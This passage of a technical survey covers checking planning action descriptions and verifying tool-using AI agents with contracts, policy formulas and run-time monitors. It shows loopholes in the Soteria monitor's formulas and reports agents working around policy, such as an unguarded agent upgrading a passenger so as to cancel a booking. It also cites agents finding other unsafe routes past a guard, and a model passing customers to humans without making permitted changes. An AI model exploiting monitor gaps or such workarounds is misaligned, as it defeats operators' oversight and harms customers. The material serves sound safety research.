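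The SAT solver need not be trusted, because verified programs can check its evidence that a formula has no solution. The translation to Lean is a larger gap. Stein and colleagues argue on paper that it preserves the meaning of PDDL, but no one has a machine-checked proof that their Python program does so. Grounding, which replaces parameters with objects, is a similar gap. If the grounding program leaves out an action, a solvable problem can become unsolvable, and every later stage will certify correct results about the altered problem instead of the original.

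All these results depend on the proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each inference. Isabelle has many tools for finding proofs, but the kernel checks every theorem, so a bug in one of those tools leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. The three Isabelle results in the table also depend on the hardware and on the software that turns the verified definitions into a running program. These components are widely used for other purposes, so their bugs are more likely to be found than those of a planner with few users.

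The formal semantics is harder to assess because PDDL's standard is partly prose, and no proof can show that a definition captures what prose means. Agreement with VAL is some evidence, as are theorems such as the one that valid states lead to valid states. But the formal versions deliberately differ from earlier ones, for example on the minimum gap between events. A project therefore benefits from checking whether its planner and the software that executes its plans follow the same rules as the proof. A few small test cases, such as driving a truck from the depot to the depot, can reveal a difference.

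All these tools assume the domain description is correct, so even a fully verified plan checker accepts the faulty lift's bad plan, as VAL does.

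## Testing whether the description says what people meant

A program can prove that the description of a lift satisfies a formula, but whoever wrote the formula may have expressed badly what people want from the lift. Checking the formula against another formal text would leave the same problem. At some point a person has to compare a formal text with what they know about lifts, and that step can't be a proof, because a proof can only relate one formal text to another.

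People can still judge concrete cases. Someone who has never seen PDDL knows that a lift should not open its door between floors. People can also review the description line by line, or read a restatement of it in plain English. These checks cover only part of what the description implies, so they can find errors but cannot rule them out.

Some goals cannot be expressed in the formal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals, more than half of them from people with no experience of PDDL. The set was designed so that PDDL can express exactly half of the goals. If a translator returns valid PDDL for a goal in the other half, it has changed the goal.

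### Which test exposes which error

A planning task consists of a starting state and a goal. Tasks that the agent should be able to solve and tasks that should have no solution are both useful as tests.

| Error | Example in the lift | A task that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| missing precondition | "open" does not require a stationary lift | must be unsolvable: get the door open while the lift is moving |
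| extra precondition | "close" requires a moving lift | must be solvable: close the open door at a floor |
| wrong polarity | "open" requires a moving lift instead of a stationary one | the first task above, or opening the door at a floor in one step |
| missing effect | "close" leaves the door open | must be solvable: get the lift moving after the door has been open |
| extra effect | "arrive" also opens the door | must be solvable in one step: bring the moving lift to a floor with its door closed |

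Removing a precondition never breaks a plan, since every sequence of actions that worked before still works and ends in the same state. Solvable tasks therefore cannot reveal a missing precondition, however many are tested. Unsolvable tasks cannot reveal an extra precondition, because adding one never makes a new plan possible.

Errors in effects are less predictable because their consequences depend on whether preconditions or goals contain negation. Without negation, extra true facts can only help a planner, so omitting an effect that makes a fact true can only remove plans, and omitting one that makes a fact false can only add them. With negation, as in the lift example, either omission can both add and remove plans.

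Language models also make mistakes with names. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes a description with two fluents, tile-clear and tile-free, that mean the same thing. If one action sets tile-clear and another requires tile-free, the second action may never become executable. Testing the description on a solvable task would reveal this.

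### EgRAT: tests with explanations

Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, turn such tasks into an automatic procedure called EgRAT. It needs an English description of the domain, a list of names for the fluents and actions, and a set of tasks whose solvability is known. The list fixes the vocabulary, but a language model has to work out every precondition and effect. The procedure then runs as follows:

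1. The model drafts an action description.
2. EgRAT encodes the draft and each task as a propositional formula, as in other SAT-based planning, and allows plans of up to H steps. It labels each clause with the law it came from.
3. A SAT solver looks for a plan. It should find one for each solvable task and none for each unsolvable task.
4. If a task fails, EgRAT computes a minimal unsatisfiable subset: a set of clauses that cannot all be true together, but can be as soon as any one of them is removed. The starting state and the goal count as correct, so only the draft's laws can be to blame.
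5. The model receives these laws in English, along with the failed task, and revises the draft. Then the tests start again.

EgRAT works on one failed task per round, starting with solvable tasks because their explanations tend to locate the error more directly. If a revision lowers the score, EgRAT returns to the best draft so far.

In one of the paper's examples, blocks a and b are on the table, nothing is on top of them, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have a on b, and the expected plan is "pickup(a), stack(a,b)". The draft has a spurious precondition: stack(x,y) requires ontable(x), meaning that the block to be stacked must be on the table. With the expected plan filled in, two clauses conflict:

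```
pickup(a) at time 0   →  not ontable(a) at time 1
stack(a,b) at time 1  →  ontable(a) at time 1
```

Block a would have to be both on and off the table at time 1. Removing either clause removes the contradiction, so the two form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. If the solver can try other plans, the subset also needs the laws that rule those plans out, such as the law that the hand must be holding a block to stack it. EgRAT reports both laws to the model and adds that at least one of them is incorrect.

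Logic does not determine which change is right. If the model deleted the effect of "pickup" instead of the precondition of "stack", a lifted block would still count as being on the table, and the task would pass. Making the right change requires some knowledge of blocks.

A test task that is meant to be unsolvable fails if the solver finds a plan for it. EgRAT then computes which laws make that plan reach the goal. In the example, block a is on block b but is not clear, and the goal is to hold a. The draft wrongly makes "unstack" require that a is not clear, so the solver returns "unstack(a,b)". The explanation consists of that precondition and the effect that the hand holds a afterwards. This starting state could not occur with only two blocks, because there is no other block to lie on a, but it is still a good test because it isolates the faulty condition.

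Vasileiou and colleagues tested EgRAT with GPT-5.2 on six domains. Four are standard planning domains. The researchers made up the other two, one about an ant on a grid and one about windows with locks, so that the model could not have seen them in training. Each domain had ten solvable and ten unsolvable tasks. To imitate bad documentation, the researchers corrupted 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the preconditions and effects in the English text by removing some, reversing the polarity of others and adding invented ones. The model had ten rounds. In a comparison version, it learned which task had failed but got no explanation.

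| Domain | Score out of 20 with explanations (40, 60, 80 per cent corrupted) | Score without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 20, 20, 20 | 19, 10, 10 |
| Logistics | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Miconic | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 12, 10 |
| Ant | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 10, 11 |
| Window | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 10 |
| Mystery | 16, 13, 12 | 10, 10, 9 |

Fifteen of the 18 settings reached full marks with explanations, after 6.4 rounds on average, and only three did without them. A description with no actions at all would score 10 by rejecting all ten unsolvable tasks, so a score of 10 does not show that a description works. Without explanations, the best description in 12 of the 18 settings could not solve any solvable task.

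Mystery has the same structure as Blocksworld, but its names, such as "harmony" and "feast", don't indicate what they stand for. At the two lower levels of corruption, the descriptions were too permissive. They solved all ten solvable tasks but rejected only six and three of the unsolvable ones, respectively. At the highest level, the description was too strict and solved only three of the solvable tasks. Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that the names prevented the model from using its knowledge about blocks. The "pickup" example is consistent with this, because choosing between the two laws requires knowledge that the explanation does not contain.

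### What twenty passed tasks leave open

In these results, "correct" means that a description passes 20 tasks. The same tasks guided the revisions, so the score does not measure how the descriptions would do on new ones. The scores are also rounded averages of five runs, so a reported 20 could include two runs that scored 19. As in any bounded search, a task may pass as unsolvable even though it has a plan longer than H steps.

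Suppose a suite has 20 tasks for the lift, each starting in one of its three reachable states, and a draft omits the precondition of "open". All the solvable tasks pass, because a missing precondition can't make a solvable task unsolvable. The draft fails only if the goal of some unsolvable task is to have the door open while the lift is moving or between floors. The suite might instead test other impossible situations, such as a lift that is both moving and at a floor, or one that has stopped between floors. Those tasks are also unsolvable in the faulty draft, so it scores 20 out of 20.

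An extra effect can be even harder to find. Suppose that "arrive" also opens the door. The lift still has the same three reachable states and can get from each of them to every other, so no unsolvable task can expose the error. Nearly all solvable tasks pass too. The exception is bringing the moving lift to a floor with its door closed, which should take one step but now takes two, "arrive" and then "close". If the suite allows two steps for that task, the draft scores 20. But if the real door does not open by itself, a planner that has to let people out will omit "open", and the passengers will be unable to leave.

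Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, report how many errors can remain in a description that passes all its tests. They use 12 planning domains that Bercher and other colleagues had earlier damaged by randomly adding and removing preconditions and effects. The tests are plans that must work and plans that must fail at a particular step. An existing symbolic method finds the smallest set of changes that makes every test pass. On average, those changes included only 41 per cent of the true corrections. Often several sets of changes satisfy the tests, and the true one need not be the smallest.

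Language models had the opposite problem. The best of them, GLM 5.2, was given only the damaged description and relied on the names in it as clues to what its author had meant. Its repairs matched the true ones much better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87 against 0.49, but they satisfied only 82 per cent of the tests on average, and 6 per cent in one domain. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose using a model to rank the plausible repairs and a symbolic program to enforce the tests. They also warn that the models may have memorised these well-known domains during training.

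A language model can also write the tests. In Ye, Xiao and colleagues' *UniDomain* (2025), a model writes five problems for each description of a robot's actions. The model is given the fluents but not the actions, so that it can't adapt the problems to errors in the actions. The description passes if a planner solves at least three. Since all five problems are supposed to be solvable, they can't expose a missing precondition. A model also checks the plan for the hardest problem solved, looking for steps that defy common sense, such as stacking an object on itself. This check can reveal a missing precondition, but only if that plan includes a step the precondition would have ruled out.

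### How faithful model-written descriptions are

*Planetarium* reported in 2024 that language models often write planning problems that are syntactically valid but have the wrong meaning. When GPT-4o, then a leading model, translated English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, 96.1 per cent of its answers were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The best result, 34.2 per cent correct, came from a smaller model trained on the task. These two correctness figures match the range that Dantas and colleagues cite, so that range describes models from 2024.

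To judge correctness, *Planetarium* compares each answer with a reference problem. It adds to both goals every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then checks whether renaming objects can make the two problems identical. This method accepts different ways of writing the same goal, but it works for only three domains. It also covers only problem files, so the model is given the action description rather than having to write it. One common error was declaring object types that the description does not include, probably because other versions of the same domain use them.

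Two papers from 2026 also test how well models write problem files:

- NL-PDDL-Bench, from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, has 13 domains and tests small models. Without special training, 76.3 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B were valid PDDL, but a planner could solve only 9.7 per cent of those. With training and feedback from the planner, 84.9 per cent were valid, and 80.7 per cent of those were solvable. In 81.2 per cent of all cases, the outcome and the plan agreed with the reference.
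- Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accept an answer only if it is solvable, its plan passes VAL and a language model finds it faithful to the English text. With GPT-4.1 mini and one worked example, 58.3 per cent of the answers to *Planetarium* problems passed, but only 41.7 per cent matched the reference. For problems with numbers or durations the figures were 73.3 and 6.7 per cent. Here a mismatch does not always mean an error, because the comparison rejects some legitimate alternatives. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

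Feedback from a planner helps with errors that prevent it from finding a plan. If the model leaves out a road between two towns, the planner finds no route and the model can add the road. But if the goal is wrong and easy to reach, the planner still finds a plan, so its feedback doesn't reveal the error.

A language model does not reliably judge whether a description says what people meant. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and found 13 correct. The model accepted 9 of the 17 faithful answers and 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones.

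Writing the actions themselves is harder, since there is no correct description to build on. Liu and colleagues have models write whole action descriptions for ten domains and revise them with feedback from several planners. Using the revised descriptions from DeepSeek V4 Flash, planners could solve 95 per cent of the test problems, up from 53 per cent for a single attempt. With GPT-5-mini the figure rose from 71 to 93 per cent. A problem counts as solved if a planner finds a plan under the generated description, so a description that allows actions it should rule out can still score 100 per cent.

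Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the true preconditions and effects the descriptions contained. They used a model to propose matches between the true preconditions and effects and those in the descriptions, and two of the researchers verified the matches. On average, the descriptions contained 97 to 99 per cent of the true preconditions and effects. In the Movie domain, however, both models' descriptions lacked 15 per cent of the true effects, yet planners still solved every test problem. The measure does not account for preconditions and effects that a model wrongly added.

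Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a score that penalises both kinds of error. They test plans from the true description on the generated one, where a low pass rate suggests that the generated description is too strict. They also test plans from the generated description on the true one, where a low pass rate suggests that the generated description is too permissive. The score is the average of the two pass rates. Suppose the lift is moving, the goal is an open door at a floor, and we compare two-step plans. The correct description allows only "arrive, open". The faulty description, in which "open" lacks its precondition, also allows "open, arrive". The correct description's one plan passes on the faulty description, but only one of the faulty description's two plans passes on the correct one,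 so the score is (1 + ½)/2, or 75 per cent.

With GPT-5-mini, the average score over eight domains was 54 per cent without feedback and up to 72 per cent with it. The number of perfect scores rose from 17 to at most 35 out of 160 attempts. These results are much worse than the solving rates of Liu and colleagues, although the domains and the English descriptions also differ. Like any proof of equivalence, the score requires a true description for comparison, so it can be used to rate language models but not to validate a description of a new domain.

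Formal checking can be less accurate than a language model's own judgement if the translation is poor. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 translate plans into input for a model checker, which decided whether each plan was valid. The model checker was right in 95.9 per cent of the cases where it produced a verdict. GPT-5 was right 99.6 per cent of the time when it judged the plans itself. Some of the translations passed the model checker without fully expressing what the plan was meant to do.

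### Breaking the description on purpose

Mutation testing measures how good a set of checks is. A program makes small changes to a description that passes the checks, each producing a "mutant", and runs the checks on each mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the checks detect. As *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) describes, a common problem is that some mutants behave exactly like the original. No test can detect those, so they should not count towards the score. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies the method to software design diagrams and reports that undetected mutants show which kinds of fault the checks miss.

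The lift description contains five conditions and six effects. Deleting one at a time gives 11 mutants:

| Checks on the reachable states | Mutants detected |
| --- | --- |
| R: the door is never open while the lift is moving | 2 of 11 |
| R and P (an open door implies atFloor) | 4 of 11 |
| also: boarding at a floor always remains possible | 6 of 11 |
| also: the lift is never moving and at a floor at once, and moving always remains possible | 8 of 11 |

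The lift's designers asked for two properties, R and P, which miss most of the mutants. Two of the surviving mutants in the third row are serious. In one, "close" does not close the door, so the lift can never leave once the door has been open. The third check still passes because boarding is possible in that state. In the other, "start" does not make atFloor false. Each mutant suggests a property that the designers had not thought of, and the last row adds both properties.

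The three remaining mutants allow "start" when the lift is already moving, "arrive" when it is stationary and "close" when the door is already shut. The newly allowed actions change nothing in any reachable state, so no property of those states can detect the mutants. Whether they are errors depends on how the real lift responds to a redundant command.

Mutation starts from the written description, so it is poor at revealing what the writer left out. Deleting parts of the lift description, for example, never produces an action for a power failure. Deletions also don't test whether the checks catch invented laws. The lift whose door opens on arrival passes all five checks in the table, and only a mutation that adds effects would have shown that the checks miss it.

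### Single steps and clause-by-clause review

Checking single steps is a more direct way to find such errors. Each example gives a state, an action and either the complete state that should follow or a statement that the action should be impossible. One can prove each example as a small theorem about the description. The lift has three reachable states and four actions, so there are 12 examples, of which five describe steps and seven describe impossible actions. Together they detect all 11 mutants, as well as the door that opens on arrival.

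The 12 examples still don't cover a lift stopped between floors, because that state is not reachable, so a description passes whether or not "open" requires atFloor. Larger domains have far too many states to list, so people have to choose examples, preferably including states where each action should be impossible.

*Expecto*, by Lee and Heo, uses examples in the same way to test whether specifications of ordinary programs accept correct results and reject wrong ones. In their running example, a program decides where to place a bomb that clears one row and one column of a grid, so that no walls remain. A specification that only required the position to be inside the grid would accept every correct answer, so only a wrong answer, such as a position that leaves walls standing, can show that it is too weak. *Expecto* can run such tests while a language model is still writing the specification,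 because its solver treats unfinished parts as unknown functions. Lee and Heo report that this produces many more specifications that pass both kinds of test than writing the whole text at once. However, their standard for rejecting wrong results is mild, since a specification only needs to reject more than half of them.

In a clause-by-clause review, someone who knows the domain reads every precondition and effect and judges whether it is true. This can expose an invented law that no test uses. The reader does not need to know PDDL if a program restates the description in ordinary language. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) has GPT-5 turn a PDDL domain into an English manual, with one paragraph on each action's requirements and one on its effects. The manual is for a language model that plans without seeing the PDDL, but people could review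 such a manual too. However, GPT-5 might silently correct a strange law or leave it out. Fixed sentence templates, like those EgRAT uses for its explanations, avoid this but produce duller text.

Readers can judge a written line more easily than they can notice a missing one. The faulty lift's entry for "open" would read "opens the door", which is true but omits any condition on "moving". A table with a row for every action and a column for every fluent exposes the gap, because the reader has to decide whether "open" should depend on "moving". For the lift, this means 12 decisions about preconditions and 12 about effects.

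There is little evidence on how many errors such reviews find. Liu and colleagues, like Rosa and colleagues, take human judgement as the standard and do not measure how often it is wrong. A related practice, reading plans, revealed errors in far fewer of the student assignments that Coulter and colleagues graded than comparison with a reference model did, which suggests caution. Reading each law might have found more, but nobody tried it on those assignments. Even a table with no blanks covers only the actions and fluents that its author thought of. To discover the missing power failure, a reviewer has to look beyond the table and ask what else can happen to a lift.

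## Verified action descriptions in tool-using AI agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that look up a booking, write a file or issue a refund. Each tool call is an action, so a set of tools needs the same kind of description as the lift.

### Contracts and policies

A tool's contract consists of a precondition on the arguments the agent passes and a postcondition on the result the tool returns. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. The postcondition replaces an effect law, but it covers only what the tool returns. An airline's agent has only the record of its own calls and their results, not access to the whole database.

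Company policy therefore becomes a constraint on sequences of calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give the example of an airline that does not cancel a reservation once the passenger has flown part of it. In their system, Soteria, this rule becomes roughly

∀c: cancel. ∃c′: noneFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires every cancellation c to follow a call c′ to the tool that checks for flown flights, for the same reservation and with the result "none flown". It does not require that result to still be true at the time of the cancellation, so if the plane takes off after the check but before the cancellation, the agent violates the policy behind the formula while still satisfying the formula.

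Formulas can also restrict where a value comes from. For example, a formula can require a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which stops the agent from inventing a figure. But it doesn't restrict how the amount is calculated from the lookup, so a refund of twice the fare would satisfy it.

A language model drafts Soteria's contracts and formulas from the policy documents and the tools' documentation. People then check the drafts and go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data has at least one formula if tool calls can reveal a violation. They write any missing formulas by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing their results, He and colleagues still had to correct some formulas and add others.

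*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) leaves out the human review. For each new task, a language model drafts the goal, preconditions and postconditions, and a program checks only their syntax. On 144 tasks, the failure rate fell from 77 per cent for an unchecked agent to 39 per cent. This is a large improvement without human effort, but it does not guarantee that the agent will behave as intended.

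### A cancellation plan that skips a check

Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria has the language model write a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of a procedure and whose arrows are tool calls. An arrow can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold for the agent to follow the arrow. Plans can branch but not loop. Soteria's proof covers one plan, with every result that the contracts permit, whereas an invariant proof covers every sequence of actions that a description allows.

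Suppose a passenger wants to cancel, and the airline allows this within 24 hours of booking if no flight has been flown. The model might write this plan:

```
LOOKUP:  booking := getReservation(id)      then AGE
AGE:     hours := hoursSince(booking.time)  then RULES
RULES:   if hours <= 24                     then CANCEL
         otherwise                          then REFUSE
CANCEL:  cancelReservation(id)              then DONE
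```

For each stage s, Soteria computes a formula Σ(s) that summarises what is known when the plan gets there. Along each path it adds the guards and the postconditions of the tools, and where paths meet it joins their formulas with "or". It then generates three kinds of proof obligations, called verification conditions:

- **Contracts:** Σ(s) ∧ g → pre(a), for every call to a tool a behind a guard g.
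- **Progress:** Σ(s) is satisfiable, so the plan has no unreachable stages, and Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one arrow is always open.
- **Policy:** every policy formula is true wherever the plan can end.

To express the policy, Soteria adds variables that exist only in the proof: a step counter, a log of calls to each tool the policy mentions, and a record of which results contributed to which variable. "Earlier" then means a smaller step number, and "there is a call" means the log has a matching entry. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove all the conditions.

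The guards in the example are fine, because a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. At REFUSE, the cancellation formula holds trivially, since the plan has not cancelled anything. At DONE, however, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so Dafny cannot prove the formula. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed formula to the model, which tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. To repair the plan, the model must add the missing call and branch on its result, cancelling only if it is "none flown", because the tool may report that the passenger has already flown.

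Larger plans can reuse verified sub-plans, for example one for cancelling and one for refunding. The proof of the larger plan relies only on each sub-plan's contract, just as it would for a tool. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use a library of sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it wrote each plan in one piece.

### What the proof adds to the run-time check

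By default, Soteria's agent does not have to follow the verified plan. It sees the remaining steps as a flowchart, and a monitor blocks any call the agent proposes that would violate the contracts or the policy formulas. A strict mode allows only calls in the plan, but it would also block a harmless lookup of a second reservation that the passenger had asked about.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 involving files and documents. Conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, was 100 per cent for every model and benchmark. The four baselines, three of which had run-time checks, reached at most 93 per cent. Soteria's task success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's for the same model and benchmark. The largest gain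 was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent. Without a plan, this model often collected all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change.

Conformance is measured against the same formulas that the monitor uses to block calls, so the 100 per cent result confirms that the monitor works but is not evidence that the formulas express the airline's policy. In one test, an agent without guardrails upgraded a passenger to business class to make the reservation cancellable, then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin. An agent that upgraded the passenger, looked up the reservation again and checked for flown flights would satisfy both of their cancellation formulas. The eligibility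 formula also accepts any insured reservation, although a sample plan in the same paper lets insured passengers cancel only for health or weather reasons.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance, success (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance, success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unverified plan | 74, 44 | 54, 32 |
| with verification | 80, 46 | 56, 32 |
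| with sub-plans as well | 80, 50 | 58, 38 |
| with the run-time monitor as well | 100, 60 | 100, 62 |

Verification alone raised conformance by only 6 and 2 points, because the agent could still depart from the plan. Adding the monitor raised it by another 20 and 42 points and accounted for most of the gain in success. The experiment did not test a monitor with an unverified plan, so it does not show how much the proof contributes once the monitor is in place.

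Verification can enforce some rules that blocking calls cannot. In the file tasks, the agent has to read each file back after writing it. No single call violates this rule, so the monitor has nothing to block and can only detect at the end that the step is missing. The verifier can require the reading step on every path to completion.

Blocking can also leave an agent without a safe way to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. A verified plan gives a blocked agent something to return to. However, the evidence for this problem comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine principal claims their lowest certainty rating.

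The size of Soteria's advantage is also uncertain, because the main results come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent success and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without a verified plan, averaged 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the main airline experiment with this model, Soteria cost about four times as much per task as AgentSpec. On the file tasks, enforcing the rules reduced the number of tasks that the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed. Without guardrails it completed 30.2 per cent, but only 11.6 per cent without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6 per cent, all without a violation.

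### When loading a tool changes the description

Soteria's proofs assume a fixed set of tools, but many agents gain and lose tools while they run. In reconfigurable action theories, which Ji introduced in November 2026, actions can change the action description. The description has a permanent core and a fixed catalogue of optional modules. Each module contains fluents, actions, laws and an initialiser that gives the fluents their first values. Loading and unloading a module are actions with their own preconditions and effects.

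When an agent loads a module, the description before the step differs from the one after it, so the semantics has to specify which laws apply:

| Part of the loading step | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| preconditions and effect laws | the old description |
| first values of the new basic fluents | the module's initialiser |
| static laws for the resulting state | the new description |

Existing basic fluents have inertia as usual. A module's static laws can block its loading, but its preconditions cannot, because they are not yet in force. For example, if the task is finished, the agent cannot load a policy module with the constraint that taskDone must be false. R, written as a static constraint, blocks "open" in the moving lift for the same reason, even without a precondition.

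Ji's main example is an agent that has to compute 23 × 17 and starts without a calculator. The core has the fluent taskDone. The calculator module adds two basic fluents, for whether the calculator is registered and whether the answer 391 is stored. It also adds the defined fluent "ready", which is true when the calculator is registered and the task is unfinished. The agent can multiply only when "ready" is true.

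| Action | Registered | Answer stored | Ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| load the calculator | no | no | no |
| register it | yes | no | yes |
| multiply | yes | yes | yes |
| unload the calculator | (no such fluent) | (no such fluent) | (no such fluent) |
| load it again | no | no | no |

Unloading the calculator removes the three fluents, rather than making them false, and removes the action "multiply". Reloading it does not restore the answer, because the initialiser supplies the same starting values as before. An agent that needs 391 later has to save it outside the module before unloading.

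### When existing behaviour stays the same

A designer who adds a tool to a verified agent needs to know whether the old proofs still hold. Ji proves a preservation theorem for modules that may read existing fluents but do not change them. The module must meet four conditions:

1. Its static laws determine only its own new defined fluents. They give each of them exactly one value, without circular dependencies, and include no constraints.
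2. Its effect laws change only its own basic fluents, and existing actions never make such a fluent both true and false.
3. It adds no preconditions to existing actions.
4. Its initialiser always permits at least one set of starting values.

Under these conditions, each existing action (except loading and unloading) has the same possible results for the existing fluents as before. The proof again examines each candidate state's reduct, which is the set of caused literals. The new module adds only literals about its own fluents to this set, so it cannot cause or contradict a literal about an existing fluent. The conditions also ensure that the new fluents always get consistent values, so the module cannot remove an existing successor.

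The calculator meets all four conditions. It reads taskDone but changes only its own fluents, and its only precondition applies to its own action, "multiply". Finishing the task therefore has the same effect on taskDone with or without the calculator.

The loading step needs a separate check. If the old description has no effect laws for loading the module, the existing fluents are guaranteed to keep their values if and only if static laws and inertia allow no other outcome. This guarantee fails under static laws where a lamp being on causes a fan to be on, and vice versa, since both could come on while a calculator module loads.

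If the module also passes this check in every state, an invariant about existing fluents needs no new proof after loading, as long as no other module is loaded or unloaded. This is because existing actions have the same results as before, and the module's own actions do not change those fluents.

Many useful modules fall outside the theorem. A tool that writes to a shared file changes an existing fluent, so the designer has to prove the invariants again. A security policy also falls outside it, because it is meant to block existing actions. If that is its only effect on the existing fluents, it cannot break an invariant about them, but it can make a goal unreachable.

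### Comparing descriptions with real software

These theorems are about descriptions, so they apply to an agent only if its software behaves as described. Ji tested this for three agent harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands. Each test ran a sequence of tool calls, component changes and file operations on the real software. Before each operation, Ji used the model to predict whether the harness would carry it out or refuse it, and what the next state would be.

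The most detailed test uses a DeepSeek plugin that lets an agent change a file only if the agent has seen the current version. The model represents the plugin as a module with two fluents, "seen" and "fresh". Reading the file makes both true, and a change by another program makes "fresh" false. In the recorded run, the harness blocked a write before the agent had read the file, and blocked another after an outside change. With the plugin unloaded, the agent could overwrite an outside change it hadn't seen. After the plugin was reloaded, the harness blocked writes until the agent had read the file again.

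| Harness | Operations attempted | Carried out | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Harness | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Pi | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| OpenHands | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The models predicted all 76 outcomes correctly, including the resulting states. Several tests depended on distinctions that a designer could easily get wrong. In Pi, disabling a tool changes only a fluent and leaves the tool's definition registered. In OpenHands, removing a tool that doubles numbers makes further calls to it fail, but a report containing its earlier result remains readable.

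This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from eight recorded sequences and each model is small and finite. In the DeepSeek model, the file can have only seven different contents. The model has 35 configurations and 18 actions, which gives 630 combinations, and the run described above tries 15 of them. Many of the others differ only in the text of the file, so this ratio understates the coverage. But Ji both wrote the models and chose the sequences, so the same mistaken assumption could affect both.

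The models also describe one action at a time, so overlapping calls would need separate start and finish actions. In the OpenHands test, Ji compared the tool lists only after the harness had processed each change notice, so the test does not cover a call made while a tool is disappearing. Ji acknowledges that formal checks cannot prove that the laws match the software.

Larger models can quickly become slow to search. On generated examples in which an agent has to load, use and unload a series of tools, finding a plan for 64 tools took a median of 195 seconds. With 128 tools, every attempt reached the 20-minute time limit without finding a plan.

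### When a tool breaks its contract

Soteria proves that if every tool satisfies its contract, every run of the plan satisfies the policy. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status is still active, its postcondition has failed and the proof no longer applies to that run. Soteria then aborts the run, because the formula Σ for the next stage contains the failed postcondition and may describe a situation that does not exist. Lifschitz's theorem for STRIPS makes a similar assumption, since its conclusion about a plan requires every operator to be sound for the real action.

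Aborting prevents further steps but does not undo earlier ones. If the refund tool breaks its contract after a successful cancellation, the passenger has neither a reservation nor a refund. The monitor also checks only what a tool returns, so a tool that returns "cancelled" without changing the database passes the check.

After a network timeout, Soteria instead keeps the plan at the same stage and returns the error to the model, which can try again. Retrying is safe for a lookup, but a payment may have gone through before the connection failed, in which case a second attempt would charge the customer twice. A contract for such a tool would have to cover repeated calls.

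An article by the University of York (2026) argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether its modelling assumptions still hold. For example, a self-driving car validated for good visibility must detect when visibility gets worse and determine how this affects safe driving. Soteria checks each result to detect violations of tool contracts, but it responds to every violation in the same way because it has no model of what the agent can still do safely.

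### Can anyone model the real environment well enough?

Airline databases and file systems are comparatively easy to describe, because people designed their rules. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" are more ambitious, and some researchers hope to use them to obtain guarantees about drones or machines that synthesise DNA. These proposals combine a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

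In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only replaces the task of arguing that the AI system is safe with the task of arguing that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, is not against formal verification, but he thinks its advocates claim too much for it.

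Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof covered errors in the program, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

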